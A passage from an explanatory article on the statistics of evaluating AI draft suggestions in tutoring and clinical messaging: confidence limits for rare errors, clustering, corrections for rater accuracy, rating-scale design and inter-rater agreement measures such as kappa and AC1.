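The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a zero count to ask how thorough the search was and how many patients there were. The search for harmful drafts from LearnLM covered the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The limit is therefore 3/926, or 0.32%, which is four times the limit for the full set and applies only to the kind of drafts that tutors change.

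### The drafts nobody checked

All these limits describe chance variation and assume that somebody checked every draft. No statistical interval allows for errors in the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, but one can assume an error rate for those drafts and see how the total changes. Statisticians call this a sensitivity calculation, which is unrelated to the rater sensitivity discussed below. The table rounds to whole errors.

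| Assumed error rate in approved drafts | Errors missed | Total errors | Rate across all 3,617 | Share of errors that tutors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 0.14% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 8 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 13 | 18 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 1% | 27 | 32 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 2% | 54 | 59 | 1.6% | 8% |

If 1% of the approved drafts contained an error, about 32 drafts would be wrong in total and the error rate would be about 0.9%, six times the published figure. The last column helps readers judge how believable each row is. In the 1% row, the tutors would have corrected only five of the 32 wrong drafts, which seems low, though the trial's data can't rule it out.

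Even seven missed errors, or about one in every 380 approved drafts, would make the interval misleading. They would bring the total to 12 and the trial's own error rate to 0.33%, which is above the upper limit of the interval calculated from its published count.

A random audit of the approved drafts would narrow the range. If 300 of them contained no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate for approved drafts at 1%, and the last row of the table would be unnecessary. The earlier hypothetical result of two errors in 500 would give a wider interval of 0.05% to 1.4% for approved drafts, or 0.17% to 1.2% for all drafts once the five known errors are added.

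### Drafts that resemble each other

The binomial formulas treat each draft as a separate draw. But drafts from one tutoring session share a pupil, a question and a conversation, and if the model misreads the pupil's answer in one message it may well repeat the mistake in the next. Five errors from five sessions are better evidence about the model's error rate than five errors from one. (Two of LearnLM's five errors involve probability questions. The team doesn't say whether they came from the same session.)

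The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ. When errors are rare and one draft in a session is wrong, the chance that another draft from that session is also wrong is close to ρ. The value is 0 if the drafts are independent and 1 if all the drafts in a session are right or wrong together, in which case a researcher learns no more from a whole session than from a single draft.

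The *design effect* uses ρ to measure how much information is lost because items are clustered. For clusters of *m* items each, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate.

The LearnLM team analysed 467 supervised sessions, with about eight drafts per session, or slightly fewer if some of the 3,617 drafts came from sessions outside that analysis. The team didn't publish a ρ for errors. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, and the 3,617 drafts would be equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones. The Wilson interval would widen from 0.06–0.32% to about 0.05–0.41%.

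That is a fairly mild case. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Large clusters can reduce the effective sample size considerably even when the items within them are only slightly correlated. Seventeen tutors supervised the LearnLM drafts, about 213 each. Although the model wrote the drafts, the error count depends on which errors the tutors corrected, and some tutors read more carefully than others. If ρ between drafts handled by the same tutor is just 0.01, the design effect is 3.1 and the effective sample is under 1,200 drafts.

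With so few tutors, an estimate of how much they differ is unreliable. To account for this, Anglin widens the interval further by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of clusters, which would be 2.12 for 17 tutors. In simulations with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, a simplified Wilson interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time with the design effect alone and 94.7% with both adjustments. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested a different set of methods on clustered exam questions and found that only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in gave reliable intervals at every sample size. The two studies agree that ignoring the clusters makes intervals too narrow.

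Kaur also warns against using an effective sample size in the exact interval formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent items and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the raw count alongside one from a model that allows for clustering.

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ within sessions by counting sessions instead of drafts. If LearnLM's five errors came from five different sessions, 1.1% of the 467 sessions had a known error, with exact limits of 0.35% and 2.5%. Sessions with the same tutor or pupil may still resemble each other. The numerator and denominator must also be counts of the same thing. Kaur gives an example from the safety results for Anthropic's model Claude 2. Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say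 how many of those were harmful. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive individual answers, and the rate per answer can't be calculated from the published figures.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Auditors miss some errors and flag some drafts that are fine. If a team has tested its raters against a reference standard, it can correct the rate for both. Of the drafts with an error, raters flag a share equal to their sensitivity. Of the drafts without one, they wrongly flag a share equal to one minus their specificity. The observed rate is the sum of the two:

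observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Take raters with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 who flag 3% of drafts. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.68, or about 1.5%. In 10,000 drafts, the numbers would look like this:

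| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 103 | 44 | 147 |
| Drafts without an error | 197 | 9,656 | 9,853 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The raters are right about 98% of the error-free drafts, but there are so many more of those than drafts with errors that two thirds of the flags are false. The raters also miss nearly a third of the real errors, but too few to offset the false flags. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when false flags outnumber missed errors and when the reverse is true. For these raters, the two are equal at a true error rate of 6.25%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. Most of the disputed error rates in live tools are well below 6.25%.

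#### Where the correction breaks down

If the same raters flagged 1% of drafts, the formula would give a true rate of −1.5%. A negative rate means that the raters flagged fewer drafts than they would be expected to flag by mistake at the supposed specificity, even if every draft were error-free. This could be chance, but more likely the specificity figure is wrong for this material. Rounding the rate up to zero hides the problem. With LearnLM's 0.14%, any specificity below 99.86% would give a negative rate, and few audits could measure specificity that precisely.

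The correction also becomes unreliable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. At exactly 1, raters flag wrong and correct drafts at the same rate, so their flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Just above 1, small changes in the observed rate produce large changes in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in this region.

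For rare errors, the most common problem is uncertainty about specificity. In the example, a specificity of 0.975 instead of 0.98 would halve the corrected rate to 0.7%, and 0.985 would raise it to 2.2%. Suppose the team had estimated specificity from 500 error-free drafts, of which the raters passed 490, and sensitivity from 50 wrong drafts, of which they flagged 35. If those estimates were exactly right, the interval for the true rate in the 10,000 drafts would be about 1.0% to 2.0%. Lee and colleagues' formula, which allows for the uncertainty in both estimates, gives an interval from zero to 3.2%. The team could narrow this interval by testing the raters on more error-free drafts, but reading another 10,000 drafts would barely help.

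Epidemiologists had the same problem in April 2020, when a Stanford team tested 3,330 people in a Californian county for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020, *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*). If the test's specificity was 98.5%, about that many would have tested positive even if nobody in the county had been infected. The Stanford team's interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allowed the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories.

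Raters' accuracy can vary in the same way. For instance, a sensitivity measured mostly on wrong sums will probably be too high for an audit full of misquoted answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction carefully. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and tested it on 164 pairs (sensitivity 0.871, specificity 0.968). To get an interval, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, which accounts for clustering, and redrew both accuracy figures each time. They still had to assume that those figures held across all 65,704 pairs.

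The accuracy figures also need to be in the same unit as the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of automated customer agents. The model caught about a fifth of the *patterns* of failure, but the error rate to be corrected was per turn of conversation, so the paper presents its corrected figures only as an illustration.

The checking model reported an error rate of 0% in the researchers' main batch. The formula doesn't help in this case, because with perfect specificity it returns zero whatever the sensitivity. The researchers conclude that without separate human checks, a reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate. If the sensitivity is known, a version of the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3/(*n* × sensitivity). For zero flags in 3,617 drafts and a sensitivity of 0.2, the limit is 0.41%, compared with 0.08%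 for a perfect rater.

A simple way to avoid most of these difficulties is to have an expert recheck every flagged draft, which in the example means 300 out of 10,000. If the expert is always right, the recheck removes the 197 false flags and specificity no longer matters. The corrected count is then the 103 confirmed errors divided by the sensitivity of 0.70, or 147. This still requires an estimate of sensitivity, for example from planted errors.

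### How many drafts it takes to tell 0.5% from 1%

Kaur calculates that a company testing whether a new model has halved the old one's error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, would need about 4,670 items from each. This assumes a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, would need about 3,679 from each.

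The test needs many drafts because it depends on the number of errors, and errors are rare. In 4,670 drafts from each model, the old model would make about 47 errors and the new one about 23. Counts like these vary by roughly their square root, so the difference of about 23 has a standard error of about 8, which is just small enough for a reliable result. With 500 drafts from each model, the expected counts would be 5 and 2.5, and it would not be surprising if the new model made more errors than the old one.

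It is easier to show that a single model's error rate is below a fixed ceiling. If the true rate is 0.5% and the ceiling is 1%, a one-sided test needs about 2,000 drafts. Finding no errors in 299 drafts would also rule out a 1% rate, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% would achieve that less than a quarter of the time. Measuring a very low rate precisely is much harder. By McGrath and Burke's figures for the exact confidence interval, estimating a rate of about 1% to within two fifths of its value takes about 3,300 items, and estimating a rate of about 0.1% equally precisely takes 34,000. LearnLM's 3,617 drafts would have been enough to measure an error rate of 1% with that precision, but they were too few for one near 0.14%.

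These figures all assume independent drafts and perfect raters. With a design effect of 1.7, the company would need about 7,900 drafts from each model instead of 4,670. If the drafts were independent but the raters were those from the example above, and nobody rechecked their flags, the observed rates would be 2.3% and 2.7%, and the company would need about 33,000 drafts from each model.

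## Grading suggestions on short scales

Because errors are rare, telling an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes thousands of drafts. Grading provides some information from every draft. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians grade replies drafted by three systems to 51 patient messages. On a five-point scale for overall quality, one system scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the other two, give or take about 0.15. Counting errors in replies to 51 messages could not have separated the systems that clearly unless one of them was wrong very often.

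Grades also cover severity and usefulness, which a yes-or-no count leaves out. Such a count treats a wrong appointment time the same as a wrong dose, and it records a true but useless reply as a success. But a grade measures whatever the raters had in mind, which may not be accuracy, so a tool can earn better grades than another and still make more factual errors.

### Building a grading task

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier version of Penda Health's AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Kenyan physicians graded the model's responses in 1,469 patient visits.

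The form had at least 30 numbered questions, most with two to four worded answers. Raters judged separately whether a response dealt with the patient's problem, followed local guidelines, contained a hallucination, contained harmful advice and was helpful. These are the *dimensions* of the rubric, the written grading instructions. Because they are separate, a rater can record that a response was helpful in general but wrong about a drug.

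The team chose 30 physicians from 162 applicants and trained them in a half-day workshop. Each physician then graded 30 practice records, which four of the researchers had already graded and discussed until they agreed on every answer. A physician passed if no answer was two or more steps from the agreed one and no more than half were one step away. On questions about harm, a physician could answer "low" when the agreed answer was "moderate", but could not confuse "low" with "severe". All the physicians passed. The training may have been very good, but the test was also fairly lenient, since a physician could be one step off on half the questions and still go on to grade real records.

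The wording of each point matters as much as the training. "Poor" means different things to different people, but "I would rewrite this before sending it" describes a decision a rater can imagine making. Examples also help if raters see them before they start. In the AI scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate the severity of each error from 0 to 5. The guidance described 0 as negligible risk and 5 as potentially serious and imminent harm, and left the rest to the physician's judgement. One physician gave a 2 to a draft that told a patient to take a medicine for a month when the real instruction was conditional. An improper dose got a 4, and a mistaken instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, got a 5. With one physician per note and no shared examples, it is impossible to tell whether the patients were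 in different degrees of danger or the physicians used the scale differently.

Raters should not know which tool wrote each draft, and they should see the drafts in random order. A mediocre reply looks better after a terrible one, and random order at least stops the same tool from benefiting every time. Cao and colleagues did both, but raters can still recognise a tool by its style. Some of their clinicians remarked that the drafts from Epic's tool offered reassurance without answering the question, and a clinician who had noticed this could probably recognise that tool's later drafts.

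The last choice is how many people grade each item. Cao and colleagues had all six clinicians grade every reply. Agweyu and colleagues had one physician grade most visits and a second grade a random 10% without seeing the first one's answers. A team that can collect 600 ratings can have 600 drafts graded once or 100 drafts graded six times. The first is better for finding rare bad drafts, and the second for getting a dependable grade for each draft.

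Relying on one rater per item also gives a strict rater a lot of influence. In the Penda study, one physician assigned 10 of the 37 ratings of major safety concern, although no rater graded more than about 8% of the visits. When the team reviewed the 37, it found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes.

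### Two, three or five points

On a two-point scale, graders mark each suggestion as acceptable or not. In the hospital pilot by Afshar and colleagues that Hu and colleagues summarise, clinicians gave each draft a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This is quick, and the share of acceptable drafts is easy to understand. But an excellent draft and one that barely passes get the same mark, so the share would not change if a new version of the system improved every acceptable draft but no others.

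A three-point scale can include a category for drafts that are usable after some work. Yan and colleagues (2024), also in Hu and colleagues' review, asked physicians whether they would send, edit or reject each draft. Clinicians do all three in the inbox, so these answers are easier to apply than "good", "fair" and "poor". The scale's weakness is that "edit" covers both deleting a greeting and replacing a paragraph of wrong advice.

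A five-point scale can separate light edits from heavy ones, but it also requires raters to make finer distinctions, and one person's 3 is easily another's 4. Cao and colleagues found that their clinicians often differed by no more than a point. A one-point difference hardly matters between 4 and 5, but it matters a great deal between 2 and 3 if 2 means "reject" and 3 means "usable".

Adding points to a scale doesn't help if nearly everything gets the top score, a problem called a *ceiling effect*. In the Davis pilot, 68% of the notes got the maximum quality score, so the scale could not rank those notes against each other. Cao and colleagues also asked how much editing each reply needed, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (major). The two better systems got a 1 for about 70% of their replies, which left little room for either to beat the other. Their averages were 1.46 and 1.41, a difference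 that could easily be due to chance.

Merging rating categories in the final report can create a ceiling effect that was absent from the original ratings. Agweyu and colleagues report that 97% of responses addressed the clinical issues in the notes, a figure that combines 83% that did so fully with 14% that mostly did. A later version of the tool could move many responses from "mostly" to "fully", but the combined figure could rise by at most three points.

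The middle option on an odd-numbered scale needs its own definition. A 3 out of 5 could mean that a draft is average, that half of it is excellent and the other half wrong, or that the rater can't judge it. A separate "cannot judge" answer covers the last case. A scale with an even number of points, like the four-point editing scale, has no middle, so it forces a decision even from raters who are truly undecided. Neither kind of scale is always better. If the purpose is to find unacceptable drafts, the choice between them matters less than making sure the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls between two clearly worded points.

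### When two tools have the same average

In this invented example, raters grade ten drafts from each of two tools on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 mean the draft is unacceptable.

| | Ten ratings | Mean | Median | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Tool B | 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 3 of 10 |

The means are identical, but three of Tool B's drafts are unacceptable and none of Tool A's are. The median is even more misleading, because it puts Tool B ahead. A professional who reads every draft carefully might still prefer Tool B because most of its drafts are excellent, but Tool A is much safer for someone in a hurry.

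The mean also depends on the steps between grades being the same size, which the ratings alone can't establish. Grades on a short scale are ordered categories, so a 4 is better than a 3, but not necessarily by as much as a 3 is better than a 2. If the five points were worth 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 1 to 5, Tool A would average 4.0 and Tool B 3.7. If they were worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, Tool A would average 4.1 and Tool B 4.7. Both sets of values keep the grades in order, but they change which tool has the higher mean.

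Averaging grades can still be reasonable. If one tool gets more high grades and fewer low ones wherever the scale is divided, its average is higher under any spacing that keeps the grades in order. Researchers can also check a comparison of means with rank-based tests, which depend much less on equal steps. Cao and colleagues did this and reached the same conclusions. But neither a mean nor a rank test shows how many drafts were unacceptable. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of drafts at each point, which takes one line per tool and lets readers choose their own cut-off.

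### The Bridge ratings

When a maths tutor presses a button, Tutor CoPilot suggests replies using a method called Bridge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed the method with experienced maths teachers in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. In Bridge, before replying to a pupil's mistake, someone decides what kind of error the pupil made, what strategy to use and what the strategy should achieve. The researchers wanted to know whether language models wrote better replies when given these decisions.

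The researchers took real chats between novice tutors and pupils in grades one to five, and collected new replies from expert teachers and from three models, each under four conditions. Teachers recruited online then compared each new reply with the one the original tutor had sent. Three teachers judged each pair, with 40 pairs for each source of replies. The teachers did not know who or what had written the replies, and the order within each pair was random.

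Each comparison had four questions: which reply was more useful, which was more caring, which sounded more human, and which the teacher would rather send. Each question had five possible answers. For usefulness, they ran from "much more useful" for one reply, through "somewhat more useful" and "equally useful", to "much more useful" for the other. The researchers coded the answers from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the new reply. The middle option, 0, has a definite meaning on this scale, which is that the two replies were equally good.

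| Source of the new reply | Preferred | Useful | Caring | Human-sounding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teachers | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4 without decisions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with an expert's decisions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 with its own decisions | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 with random decisions | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

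The results favour the method, since GPT-4 did about as well with its own decisions as with an expert's, and much worse with random ones. It also got positive scores for sounding human, even though the original replies came from human tutors. Those tutors relied on stock phrases such as "Good try", and teachers apparently found GPT-4 less mechanical.

The paper's headline result is that expert decisions made GPT-4's replies 76% more preferred, which is the rise from 0.54 to 0.95 divided by 0.54. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would have scored 3.54 and 3.95, a rise of 12%. On the original scale, random decisions reduced GPT-4's score for caring by 119% compared with expert ones. The difference in points is the same on both scales, so it is safer to quote.

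Averaging the four questions can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Llama 2, a model from Meta, received an expert's decisions, its usefulness score rose from 0.48 to 0.56 and the teachers were more inclined to prefer its replies. But its score for sounding human fell from 0.68 to 0.41, and the overall average fell from 0.53 to 0.49.

None of the four questions is about whether the reply is true. In one chat, a pupil suggested that 15 − 6 was 11, and the tutor answered only that it was a good effort. GPT-4, without decisions, told the pupil this was correct and repeated that 15 − 6 equals 11. A teacher could mark this reply as less useful but had nowhere to record that it was false. Wang, Zhang and colleagues print it as an example but don't give its scores. If two such replies in 40 had each received the lowest score for usefulness and the other 38 had averaged 0.67, GPT-4's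 average for usefulness would still have been 0.54.

The scores are also relative to the original tutors' replies. An average of 1 means that teachers found the new replies somewhat better than those of the novices, who had sometimes written very little. The ratings are good evidence that the Bridge method improves the teaching quality of a model's replies. They don't measure how often those replies, or the suggestions that tutors later saw in Tutor CoPilot, contained errors.

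### Clinicians' grades of drafted replies

Studies of drafted replies to patients usually assess accuracy as one of many qualities. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 of these studies and found no consensus on how to evaluate a draft. Some teams graded accuracy and empathy, while others graded completeness, tone, helpfulness, readability, appropriateness or potential harm, with raters ranging from a single specialist to hundreds of members of the public.

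A study that grades only accuracy can judge drafts more favorably than one that also grades other dimensions. In Scott and colleagues (2024), one of the 23, five urologists graded ChatGPT's answers to 100 patient messages. They found the answers generally accurate and easy to follow, with little potential for harm, but less complete and less helpful. They considered only 47% acceptable.

Cao and colleagues' more recent study used newer models. The messages came from the radiation oncology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and excluded simple administrative requests. Epic's drafting tool wrote one set of replies. The other two sets came from systems the clinic ran itself, in which one model looked up the patient's records and a second, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reply. A physician, three trainees, a nurse and an advanced practice provider graded each reply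 from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, clarity, empathy and overall quality. They could consult the patient's records, as they would when writing a real reply.

| System | Overall quality (1–5, higher is better) | Editing needed (1–4, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4.1 with record search | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with record search | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness, so a reader who saw only the overall grades might overestimate how much of the better systems' advantage came from being right more often. The clinicians also agreed with each other least about correctness, the dimension closest to an error count.

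They noted several clear mistakes in their written comments. All three systems advised one man with prostate cancer to repeat a blood test every six months, which was wrong for his situation. Gemini, the system with the highest average, mentioned a medicine that was not in one patient's chart and told another patient to fast before a test for prostate-specific antigen. Nobody checked every reply for errors, and Cao and colleagues warn that the comments cannot be used to compare error rates.

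The editing scores are clinicians' estimates of how much they would change a draft, and nobody timed the work. A draft that needs no editing may still take several minutes to check against the records. In most live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly all drafts needed edits before sending, even though raters in other studies often judged drafts to be as good as clinicians' own replies. The pilots used earlier models, so the gap may be smaller now.

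People who use a tool every day can also like its tone but doubt its accuracy. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, surveyed staff at a Colorado health system. Of 43 physicians and other clinicians, 65% agreed that the drafts had an appropriate tone, but only 28% agreed that there was minimal risk of giving incorrect information. They were rating the tool as a whole, not particular drafts, but their answers suggest that an overall satisfaction score would blend quite different views of tone and accuracy.

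### How much harm an error could do

A severity scale applies after a rater has found an error, and the simplest has two points. For *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed 78 answers, out of 1,664, that an automatic grader had marked as wrong. An error was clinically significant if it could influence diagnosis, treatment or patient management, and insignificant if it was unlikely to affect any of them.

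The World Health Organization's scale has five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses it to grade wrong treatment steps that researchers gave to models to see whether the models would repeat them. Moderate harm means symptoms that need more than minimal treatment, a longer stay in hospital, or lasting harm or loss of function. Severe harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life, or is major and lasting. Clinicians can picture the events in these definitions, so the grades depend less on personal taste than scores from 0 to 5 do. The definitions would be of little use for maths tutoring, where a scale might instead separate a slip that the pupil would notice from a false rule that the pupil might learn.

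Agweyu and colleagues had the physicians rate the severity and likelihood of harm separately for the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the model. The physicians found safety concerns in 547 notes and rated the possible harm as severe in 112 and life-threatening in another 25. They considered harm certain in only 42. They rated the model's own responses on a simpler scale, finding major safety concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78.

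Severity ratings for drafts usually assume that nobody corrects the error. In Chen and colleagues' (2024) study of draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, also included in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of the drafts would have posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

Combining severity ratings into one score can hide the worst cases. Taylor and colleagues gave each note up to one point for each of four kinds of error: wrongly included information, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They deducted 0.2 points for each step of severity, so a note with a single error of the highest severity scores 3 out of 4, while a note with one very mild error of each kind scores 3.2. Nineteen of the 356 notes had an error rated 4 or 5, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight notes with a potentially serious error scored 3 or more. Taylor and colleagues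 also report the 19 separately, and that number is more useful for deciding how carefully to read the drafts.

### High grades for wrong suggestions

In the Penda study, the physicians judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses followed local guidelines entirely or mostly, and they found harmful advice in 115. Only 14 responses failed on guidelines, so the same physicians judged at least 101 to be both in line with guidelines and potentially harmful. These judgments don't necessarily conflict, because a response that gives several paragraphs of sound advice and recommends one unsuitable drug can still "mostly" follow guidelines.

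The clearest comparison of grades with errors comes from a study of documents rather than live suggestions. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent forms written by physicians for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital with forms drafted by DeepSeek-V4-pro, a Chinese model. Three rheumatologists graded the forms on 13 items without knowing the source. The median total was 60 for the model's forms and 50 for the physicians' forms, mostly because the model covered risks, benefits and alternatives more fully.

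On one of the 13 items, faithfulness to the patient's records, the model's forms and the physicians' forms both had a median score of 4. Two other physicians then checked every clinical statement against the records, with a third to settle disagreements. They found hallucinations in 19 of the model's 70 forms and in none of the physicians'. The hallucinations were typically medically reasonable guesses presented as facts about the patient.

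The grade probably failed to reflect the hallucinations for two reasons. If each item is scored from 1 to 5, as the scores suggest, the worst possible fidelity mark lowers a form's total by only four points, and the model led by ten. The rheumatologists also gave one fidelity mark to a whole form, and a false but plausible sentence is easy to miss when the rest reads well. They had the same records as the physicians who found the hallucinations, but a different task.

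Asking about accuracy separately prevents good writing from making up for a false statement in an answer's grade. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 25 teachers to judge answers to questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had sent to a chatbot. The judges graded relevance and helpfulness on five-point scales and also said whether each answer contained inaccurate information. They found inaccuracies in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web pages used for comparison. The chatbot also received better grades, but those grades alone could not have shown that it had fewer reported errors.

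A yes-or-no answer is more useful if the rater also has to quote the false statement, because a second reader can then check it. Agweyu and colleagues' physicians reported hallucinations in 50 responses, and the team later sorted them by the physicians' comments. Some of the errors were easy to understand, such as the model reading "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In 20 of the 50, the comments didn't explain well enough what was wrong.

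Another approach is to list the unacceptable errors before grading starts and report them separately from the score. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, did this for summaries of laboratory studies that drug companies submit before testing a medicine in people. An assessor scored the drafts from 0 (not present) to 3 (fully compliant) on many criteria. The team defined a critical error as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator would interpret the drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance, such as omitting a mandatory dose analysis. The paper reports no critical errors, but it also reports that the drafts omitted that analysis every time. The team, which included employees of the software's maker, doesn't explain the contradiction.

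A stricter rubric can cap a draft's overall grade at its score for correctness. If a draft gets 5 for completeness, clarity and empathy but 1 for correctness because it states the wrong dose, its average is 4, which looks good, but the cap lowers its grade to 1. Cao and colleagues averaged these same four dimensions with equal weights when choosing models in their pilot phase, and note that no validated weighting exists. A cap avoids the need for one because high scores on the other dimensions can't make up for a low score on correctness.

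If any factual error caps a draft's grade at 1, a chat message with a miscounted number gets the same grade as a draft with a dangerous dose, so the cap should depend on severity. A capped average could also fall either because a tool makes more errors or because its correct drafts have become less helpful, and readers can't tell which from the average alone. And a cap does nothing when the rater misses the error, as the rheumatologists in Beijing seem to have done with many of the model's guesses. It is safer to have someone check the statements first, and then report the error rate, the severity of the errors and the grades of the error-free drafts separately.

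## How agreement between raters is calculated

All the error counts and grades described so far depend on a rater's judgement, and another rater might have judged differently. Researchers therefore ask two or more people to judge the same suggestions without conferring, then calculate how far they agree. There are several ways to calculate agreement, and for the same judgements one can give 0.48 and another 0.96.

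### Two raters and 100 suggestions

In this invented example, raters A and B each read the same 100 suggestions and flag the ones that contain a factual error.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A passes | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of suggestions on which the two raters made the same decision. Here both raters flagged 2 suggestions and both passed 94, so raw agreement is 96 out of 100, or 0.96.

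Two people who each flagged four suggestions at random would agree nearly as often. Each passes 96% of the suggestions, so by chance they would both pass 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of them and both flag 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. The sum, 92.32%, is the *chance agreement*.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far the raters got beyond chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), and the formula is

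kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, this is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0368 / 0.0768, or 0.48. Random flagging would produce 7.68 disagreements in 100 suggestions, and A and B had 4, which is 48% fewer. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Raw agreement means little unless a report also includes how often raters used each category, because chance agreement depends on it. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of the cases. If they called half the operations appropriate, chance agreement would be 50%, and the best pair would have a kappa of 0.65. If they called 80% appropriate, chance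 agreement would be 68%, the best pair's kappa would fall to 0.45, and the worst pair would have agreed less often than expected by chance.

A simpler measure ignores the suggestions that both raters passed. A and B made eight flags between them, and four of those were on suggestions that the other rater also flagged. The *agreement on errors* is 4/8, or 0.50, so when one rater flags a suggestion, there is an even chance that the other did too. In machine learning, this measure is called the F1 score. Some researchers instead divide the two suggestions that both raters flagged by the six that either flagged, which gives 0.33, so a report needs to specify the formula.

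Agreement on errors does not correct for chance, but chance has little effect on it here. Two raters flagging at random would both flag only 0.16% of suggestions, so the figure is very close to kappa.

### AC1 and the problem of guessing

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all items fall in one category. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, attributes this to the way kappa calculates chance agreement, which treats every rating as a possible guess. Gwet's alternative, *AC1*, uses kappa's formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. This estimate assumes that raters guess on only some items, and that when at least one of them guesses, they agree half the time.

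Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two categories. If *p* is the average share of items they flag, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for raters who pass everything and 1 for raters who flag exactly half. For A and B, *p* is 0.04, so guessing affects an estimated 15.4% of the suggestions. The chance agreement is half of that, 0.077, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 0.96.

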